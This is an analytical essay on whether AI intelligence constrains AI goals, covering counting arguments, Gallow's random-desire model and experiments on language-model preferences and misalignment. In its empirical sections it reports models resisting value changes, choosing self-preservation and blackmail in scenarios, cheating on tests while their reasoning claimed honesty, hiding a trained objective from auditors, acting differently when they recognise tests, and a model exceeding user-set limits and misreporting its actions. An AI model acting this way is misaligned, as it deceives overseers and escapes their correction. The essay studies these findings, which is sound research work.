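The original post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Someone who looked only at the sample space would therefore be very surprised to meet a clever animal with legs. Yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that regularly produces legs. According to the author, nobody knows how hard it is to find one that regularly produces AIs that don't kill us.

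The example shows that something can be rare in a sample space and common in the world, but it gives no reason to think that friendliness will be common. Natural selection favours legs where they help animals get around. Whales, though much cleverer than mice, descend from animals that lost their legs in the sea. Friendly AI would be common if an AI had to be friendly to do well by whatever standard its developers apply.

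The two participants disagreed less than it seemed. The first offered made-up figures in which a random network that happened to be superintelligent had one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. Training it to predict human writing raised the chance to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The first participant acknowledged that, with numbers like these, nearly everything depends on the training. The second agreed that counting gives some evidence, but thought it deserved less weight the further it was from how people really train AI.

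### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, works out what would follow if a superintelligence's desires really were a random draw. He grants this assumption for the sake of argument, though he considers it reasonable to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. His agent is called Sia. There is a finite list of ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds, and her desires give each world W a number D(W). She chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

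EU(A) = the sum over all worlds of D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability she gives to world W if she performs act A. Since we don't know D, Gallow spreads probability over all the desires she could have. He wants to avoid favouring any of them, so he imposes three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree.
- Each world is as likely to exceed that degree by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
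- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

So for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If she faces a single decision with n options, and each world includes a record of which one she took, every option has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being her choice, which is at least 25% with three options and 12.5% with four. This means we can't rule out any option if we know nothing about her desires.

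Nevertheless, Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. If our uncertainty about how much she likes each world follows the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, then our uncertainty about EU(A) has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the sum of the squares of the P_A(W). This is σ for an act that is certain to lead to one world, but σ/2 for an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, because likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several.

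She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that keeping them lets her choose later between two prizes, while changing them makes her certain to pick the first. Then keeping them gives her the better of two possible worlds, and changing them leads to a third. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that her favourite is one of the two she can reach by keeping her desires.

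Finally, she favours acts that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, there is a 10% chance that she likes today's best, so she waits 90% of the time. This is different from wanting to survive, as Gallow shows with a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. With random desires she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, and that we need careful empirical work on which desires future AIs are likely to have.

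Critics on LessWrong objected to comparing single acts, because many different plans can begin with the same step. If Sia has 1,000 equally likely plans and 900 begin with improving her technology, there is a 90% chance that she will start with that. Gallow's own result about waiting works the same way. In his reply, Gallow said it matters whether Sia chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it or decides afresh at each stage. He was not at all confident about what random desires would lead her to do in the case the critics had in mind.

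The second bias is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals in order to achieve them, because of what happens when an agent gives up a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the strength of such arguments is still under investigation. They add that an AI that wanted power might not want it enough to wipe us out, just as states that seek power don't always destroy their rivals.

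Gallow's third condition is very strong. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips would probably also like one with a million and one, but under his condition we can't infer the second from the first. The bias against chance also depends on how finely we divide up the worlds. Suppose an act leads to one world for certain. If we then include the weather in our description of the world, and four kinds of weather are equally likely, the act leads to one of four worlds and its standard deviation halves. Dividing the results of some acts more finely than others changes which act Sia is most likely to choose, so Bertrand's problem affects this model too.

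### Giving simple goals more weight

A forecaster could give simpler goals more probability instead of treating all goals as equally likely. In the usual formal version, each goal gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in some language. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe is then 1,024 times less likely.

This is closer to counting than it sounds. Suppose a 100-bit string describes a certain goal whenever its first 20 bits have the right values. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 of the 2^100 possible strings describe that goal, which gives it a probability of 2^−20. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a program that specifies only "the goal is" and takes the rest from whatever random bits are in memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies "the goal is helpfulness", and its goal will almost never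 be helpfulness.

Another commenter asked what counting possibilities contributes once some have much more weight than others. If a coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. Someone correctly answered that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their weights, but the result then depends on the weights as much as on the number.

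The probability also depends on the language used to describe the goals. If one language needs 20 bits to describe friendliness and 12 to describe making paperclips, paperclips are 256 times as likely. In another language, with short words for things people care about, friendliness might take only 8 bits while paperclips still take 12, which would make friendliness 16 times as likely. People discussing simplicity often ignore such differences because switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but in this example a change of 12 bits reverses which goal is more likely. Carlsmith isn't sure when it is safe to ignore these differences.

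Belrose and Pope point out that if a language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" is just another word for "likely". Carlsmith wants a measure of simplicity that depends less on likelihood, and often uses the number of parameters a network needs to carry out an algorithm. A network has a limited number of parameters, so using fewer for one purpose leaves more for others. By this measure, schemers may gain little from having simpler goals. A capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values whether or not it cares about them, so a simpler goal saves parameters only in specifying which concept motivates the model. Carlsmith thinks the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving.

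### A range of probabilities

The forecaster might also refuse to give a single number. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. If she can't choose between 1/2, 1/3 and one in a million, she can say that her probability of friendliness ranges from one in a million to 1/2. Similarly, if an AI's intelligence makes good goals more probable on some functions in her set and less probable on others, she can't be confident that intelligence makes no difference to its goals.

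One objection is that people must still act, and that we can infer their probabilities from their bets. In the 2026 discussion, the participant who defended counting proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The bettor lives in a separate reality and so survives either way. Hardly anyone would refuse this bet, but accepting it shows only that someone gives survival a probability above about one in 100 billion. A forecaster whose probability ranges from one in a million to 1/2 would accept, because even at one in a million the bet is worth about $1,000 on average.

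The philosopher Adam Elga made a stronger objection in 2010, using two bets. Suppose a person's probability that an AI will be friendly ranges from 10% to 90%. She can take a bet that pays $30 if the AI is friendly and costs $20 if it isn't, and then a second bet with the payments reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of $10. But at a probability of 10% the first bet loses $15 on average, and at 90% the second does. If she takes a bet only when it gains money on average at every probability in her range, she will refuse both and miss the $10. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one bet, the first if that probability is above 40% and the second if it is below 60%.

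She could avoid this by treating the two bets as one decision and sticking to her plan, as one version of Sia does. That seems reasonable, but it only works if she knows about both bets in advance. A more serious problem is that a very wide range of probabilities makes it hard to learn. Suppose she sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the AI is friendly. A range of 10% to 90% then becomes one of 50% to 99%. But if her range includes every probability between 0 and 1, no amount of this evidence will narrow it. To learn anything, she has to rule out some extreme probabilities at the start, and if she is totally ignorant, she has no basis for choosing which.

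### Counts and weights

A count gives a probability once we know how the process that selects goals treats the things we are counting. In symbols,

P(friendly) / P(unfriendly) = (N_F / N_U) × (w_F / w_U),

where N_F and N_U are the numbers of friendly and unfriendly goals, and w_F and w_U are the average probabilities that the process gives to a single goal of each kind. In a fair raffle, every ticket has the same weight, so counting tickets is enough. For AI, suppose there are a million unfriendly goals for every friendly one. If training makes each friendly goal 10,000 times as likely as an unfriendly one, there is about a 1% chance of a friendly AI. If it makes each one 100 million times as likely, the chance is about 99%. The count is the same in both cases, and it does matter, because it determines how strongly training must favour friendly goals to make a friendly AI likely.

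But the number of unfriendly goals doesn't affect whether intelligence is evidence about goals, as long as weaker and stronger systems can have the same goals. Suppose again that unfriendly goals outnumber friendly ones by a million to one. If the training of weaker AIs makes each friendly goal a million times as likely as each unfriendly one, half of those AIs are friendly. If the training of superintelligences makes each friendly goal four million times as likely, 80% of them are friendly. The odds of being friendly are then four times as high for a superintelligence as for a weaker AI, and this would be true whether unfriendly goals outnumbered friendly ones by ten to one or by 2^100 to one.

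## What current AI systems show about abilities and goals

Experiments can show whether training shapes capable AI systems differently from weak ones, which we can't learn by counting possible goals. Researchers can now run these experiments on capable systems that Bostrom and Armstrong did not have when they wrote.

### How companies build AI models in 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. The network learns facts, languages, ways of reasoning, and what people tend to praise and condemn. But this base model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it on examples of an assistant answering requests, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more common.

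Some scores come from automatic checks, such as running a set of tests on a program the model wrote. Most conversations have no such check, so developers collect people's judgements of different answers and train a second network, the reward model, to imitate them and score the language model's answers. Either kind of score can be wrong, because the language model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task correctly, or learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly.

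Armstrong expected most of our ignorance about AIs' goals to be gone shortly before the first real AIs arrived. Forecasters do know much more now than he did in 2012. They know that today's systems are first trained on human writing and that developers want them to be helpful assistants. But they still don't know which goals this method produces, and even the developers are unsure. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say they can train a model to behave in specific ways but can't control how this affects the objectives it learns (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models).

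People outside the companies know less. When researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce one of Anthropic's experiments, they had to use other developers' models and public training tools because they did not know the details of Anthropic's methods.

Armstrong's condition is therefore only partly met. The forecaster now has some evidence about how intelligence affects goals, so she should no longer rely on the default claim alone. But she cannot use this evidence to identify the goals of next year's models, let alone those of a superintelligence that people may build in some other way.

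### Do more capable models have more similar values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Examples were receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance of a model choosing x over y was

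P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns zero into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%. If x's average is one unit higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. When no set of numbers fits a model's choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

The numbers fitted the more capable models' preferences better, and those models had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1%. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, also ranked outcomes more like one another. If these rankings count as values, the independence claim was false for these 23 models, because a model's ability was evidence about what it valued.

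Noise may explain part of this trend. If two models' true rankings have a correlation of 0.9, but half of the variation in each measured ranking is random, the measured correlation will be only 0.45. If just 5% is random, it will be about 0.86. The weaker models answered less consistently, so their values could look less similar than they were.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because developers pretrain them on much the same text. That would support the view that the building process links goals to abilities, but not the view that intelligence leads to moral truth. Some of the values they found are also poor candidates for moral truth. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed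 to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed.

A possible weakness of the study is that the models only stated preferences, and their choices had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two pieces of professional work and started on it. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences.

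The models mostly agreed about which of ten types of question they preferred, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. They agreed less about work from nine industries, where the correlation was around 0.5 to 0.6 and a few pairs of models didn't agree at all. There, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones. Noise alone can't explain this, because a noisy ranking should match a clean one better than it matches another noisy one. But the stronger models may be newer, so they could have similar preferences because their developers used similar recent methods.

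Some of these preferences are odd. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect is large enough that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences "emergent" because training objectives don't easily explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Human writing might still explain the dislike of tedium, since people complain about it so much.

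### Preferences that don't motivate

A model can rank outcomes without having the goal of bringing any of them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the earlier procedure on seven models. The rankings were equally consistent and correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used to build them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others.

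Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the prompts had promised. If the models that wrote the entries cared about the promised outcomes, they should have written better for the ones they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the quality of the entries could change at all.

| First prompt compared with second prompt | How often judges preferred the first entry, ignoring ties |
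|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard, no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% |

The outcomes the models said they preferred made no reliable difference to their writing, although the judges could detect extra effort when a prompt asked for it. By Armstrong's informal test, a system's goals are the outcomes it reliably brings about, and most of these stated rankings fail that test. However, the models wrote worse when success would lead the sponsor to fund a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting, which suggests that training can create dispositions that affect a model's work, even though many of its stated rankings don't.

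*Utility Engineering* is therefore only weak evidence that models pursue more similar ends as they become more capable, though their answers do become more similar. The results of Wang and colleagues are somewhat better evidence, because a model's choice determined what it did next. But preferring one task to another is still very different from having a final goal that would guide a superintelligence.

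### Training can have effects that nobody intended

Before the current generation of models, researchers had shown that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still dodge enemies, but it used that skill to pursue a goal its trainers had not wanted.

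More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Many other rules would have fitted the training levels equally well, so this result is evidence against the idea that training selects at random among all the goals that earn a high score.

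Training a language model on a narrow task can unexpectedly change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer requests for programming help with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The model then also gave malicious advice on other subjects and said that AIs should enslave humans. A later paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that after training on 6,000 examples, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

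Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code, not just to the code. They also got the effect by training a model on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

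The result matters for the forecaster because the effect depended on ability. Weaker models hardly showed it, while GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Other researchers found that the rate increased with size in most of the model families they tested. Even someone who knew exactly which examples the developer had used should therefore have expected worse answers from the more capable model. This differs from the earlier example of companies and hobbyists, where knowing who built an AI made its intelligence irrelevant.

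The link depended on what the models were trained on, though. More capable models behaved worse after learning to deceive users, but models trained on secure code showed no similar change. Perhaps more capable models draw broader lessons from the same examples. If so, good examples might also affect them more broadly, but this experiment didn't test that. GPT-4.1 also differs from the weaker models in ways other than ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

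The training also did not clearly give the model a new final goal. Betley and colleagues describe its behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends old medicines as a cure for boredom in the next is not necessarily pursuing a plan. According to research they review, training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature labelled a "toxic persona", so the model may be imitating a villain from human writing.

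Some evidence suggests that people could learn to predict such changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training and found that it helped predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A forecaster with access to a model's internals may therefore be less ignorant than one who knows only its training data.

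### Cheating on tests

Developers seldom deliberately train models to deceive users, but ordinary training can reward cheating. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's programming tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe AISI's attempt to reproduce this result with four publicly available models.

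In one set of experiments, the prompt described three ways to fool the tests, such as ending the program before the tests ran, and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings, because cheating earned the reward. But they didn't become consistently misaligned. In the four worst runs, the models gave misaligned responses between 4% and 6.4% of the time, averaged over six evaluations.

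In another set of runs, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats. Two Olmo models then learned to cheat without any hints in the prompt, while two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI did not. The most misaligned of these runs averaged 12.8%, mostly because it reached 65% on a single test, "Frame Colleague". When the researchers combined the documents with the hints, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned.

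These results don't reveal a simple relationship between size and misalignment, partly because OpenAI's models had already received more training than the Olmo models. But they show that a company could reward the wrong behaviour without changing a model's answers on most tests. Golechha and colleagues also found that one training setting led models to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have been misled.

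A model can also cheat constantly in training without coming to want to cheat in general. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models learned to exploit a flawed test nearly 100% of the time when each training prompt ended with a sentence about the test passing perfectly. When the researchers removed that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not "deeply internalized".

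### Giving a model an odd goal on purpose

No experiment can yet test the buildability claim, because it concerns superintelligent AI, but Marks and colleagues have tested a modest version of it. They tried to give a language model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, even when it had information showing that users would not want the result.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models. According to these documents, reward models make 52 specific errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and left the other five out of this training.

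The model also began to exploit the remaining errors, which it would have ignored if it had learned 47 separate habits. It even exploited new errors that it first read about in a news article included with a user's question. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it acts as though pursuing that objective in a wide range of situations, including ones it did not meet in training. By this definition, which resembles Armstrong's informal test, they succeeded in giving the model an objective.

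They also trained the model to hide its objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. This suggests that well-behaved answers can conceal an unusual goal, although this model had been trained to conceal it. The successful teams also had an unusually easy clue, because the training data openly described the errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

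The experiment is good evidence that developers can give a fairly capable model at least one goal that no customer would ask for. Mazeika and colleagues made a model's values more appealing by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that present levels of intelligence allow only one set of values.

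These results are still far from showing that a capable AI could have almost any goal. Pleasing reward models is an odd goal, but it is close to what reinforcement learning already rewards. A goal like counting grains of sand might be harder to train into a model, or might not survive later training. The study also doesn't establish whether the model pursues pleasing reward models as a final goal, for its own sake. A more capable model might also give up a goal that this one kept.

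### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its own model Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, though it allows for some misalignment in particular contexts. The case for trusting this assessment depends partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, which would make it harder for the model to undermine the tests. That argument will get weaker as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

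In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. It compared the model with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. In September, Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The two models had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any the company had released. But Anthropic attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating does not show that more capable models have worse goals.

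OpenAI's experience that month is more suggestive. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

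Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company wants a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to stop before finishing a task. But a more persistent model may also treat a user's limits as obstacles. If training strengthened both tendencies, this would be a good example of Garfinkel's point that one change can affect both what a system can do and what it tries to do.

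Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation yet. The published accounts all rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report did not identify the two safety tests on which the model had done worse. The company is still looking for the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it plans to keep the same base model for future versions and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. OpenAI evidently expects to change how the model behaves without giving up most of its abilities. If that works, it will be evidence that the model's abilities and behaviour were only loosely linked.

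### Yudkowsky and Soares against their critics

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think the record supports their fears. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training gives an AI complicated preferences that are practically impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. They think an AI with such preferences would kill us as a side effect once it was powerful enough.

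In an online appendix to the book, they list behaviour that they say fits this theory. An Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. In an invented scenario, several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Another model regularly cheated on programming tasks. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. They also cite chatbots that drove users to delusions and suicide.

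Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this evidence supports the opposite view. Blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are human vices, they say, so a theory that AIs acquire human drives explains them better than a theory of alien drives. They add that the behaviour is rare, given that millions of people use these systems every day. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the outcome. They acknowledge this when they say that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work.

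They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts the whole network that produces an AI's behaviour, so it is more like how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest is wrong will very probably think so too. In their view, AI developers likewise mostly get what they train for.

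The studies of emergent misalignment partly support each side. Hardly anyone expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis, so Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that developers don't know what their training will do. But the model behaved like a recognisable human villain, and training on secure code didn't have this effect. "Alien" may be the wrong word for what could go wrong, though one commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay observed that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

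Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the good behaviour of current models reveals little about their goals, because developers kept training them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt a coworker who brings cookies to the office in the same way. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The cookie example depends on what we already know about colleagues, who very rarely poison anyone. We know less about a new kind of mind. Suppose that after training, 99% of models with good goals would sound friendly, and so would 90% of models with bad goals. A forecaster who is 50% confident that a model has good goals should raise her confidence to only about 52% when it sounds friendly. If only 10% of models with bad goals sounded friendly, she should raise it to 91%. The two sides disagree partly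 about what share of models with bad goals would sound friendly, and experiments such as the one by Marks and colleagues can help to estimate it.

There is also disagreement about how much weak systems can teach us about strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat us, and that the methods must then work the first time they are used on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages. They compare a moderately powerful AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which also couldn't take over the world. Developers have made successive models more obedient by finding and fixing problems, and Barnett and colleagues think this can continue.

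Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences that a powerful AI would then satisfy, while their critics expect it to produce roughly the intended preferences. Neither argument depends on intelligence itself determining a system's goals, so the forecaster's main uncertainty here is about what training does. Even if she knew that, neither side's main argument settles whether training would have the same effect on more capable systems.

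### Why the correlation is hard to read

Some of the evidence may be misleading because models can recognise tests. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model have the same goals, and each misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real but never when it recognises a test. If the weaker model recognises 80% of tests and the stronger one 95%, they will misbehave in 2% and 0.5% of tests respectively. The stronger model will look four times as safe, although both would misbehave equally often in real use.

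Companies also put more safety work into some models than others. A more capable model may behave well because its developer spent more time correcting it. Safety work could also hide an effect of ability. If higher ability doubled the rate of bad behaviour, and stronger models received extra safety work that halved it, weak and strong models would behave equally well on average. Someone who compared released models would then see no link between ability and goals, even though stronger models would behave worse than weak ones given the same safety work.

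Current AI models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from a few developers and are trained on much of the same text, often by similar methods. Future developers might use less human writing, let AIs train other AIs, or abandon language models. A pattern that depends on human writing could then disappear, whereas a limit that comes from intelligence itself should remain.

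### Experiments that would separate the positions

Researchers could learn more by varying ability and training separately. They might train several series of models, each from small to large, using the same kinds of text and rewards within a series but different ones between series. One series could be trained on ordinary writing, another on writing that presents deception as admirable, and a third mainly on mathematics and computer code. The main positions predict different results.

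| Position | Within one series, as ability rises | Between series, as ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals are independent | The spread of goals stays the same | The series stay equally far apart |
| The building process links them | Goals may shift, in a direction that depends on the training | The series need not come together |
| Intelligence itself narrows the range of goals | Goals shift towards a limited set | The series move towards the same set |

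The Olmo models would be a practical place to start, since their developers have published the whole training process and intermediate versions. Small models can't settle the question, because a limit on goals might appear only at much higher levels of ability. But the idea that intelligence narrows goals would be harder to dismiss if the goals of the different series converged steadily over a wide range of model sizes, and less plausible if they stayed different even in the largest models.

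A second experiment could extend the work of Marks and colleagues. Researchers would choose kind, harmful and pointless goals in advance and try to install each in models of different ability. They would then train the models further on unrelated tasks and test them in unfamiliar situations. The buildability claim would gain support if pointless goals were as easy to install and as durable as kind ones at every level of ability. It would be weaker if capable models kept losing particular goals however the researchers trained them.

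Researchers could also give some of those models time to think about their goals and permission to propose changes. The results would be evidence about whether an AI revises its final goal for philosophical reasons. A model trained on a lot of moral philosophy might merely imitate people who change their minds, so the researchers would need to compare it with models trained on little or none. Those models might be less capable in other ways, which would make a fair comparison difficult.

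A forecasting contest would be the most direct test of whether knowing a model's intelligence helps predict its behavior. Before a company trained a set of models, one group of forecasters would learn how it planned to train them. A second group would learn the same details and also how capable each model turned out to be. Both would predict how the models would behave in situations that neither the models nor the forecasters had seen. If the second group did no better over many models, knowing the models' capabilities would have added nothing useful to knowing how they were trained. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics could all enter the contest, recording their predictions before anyone saw the results.
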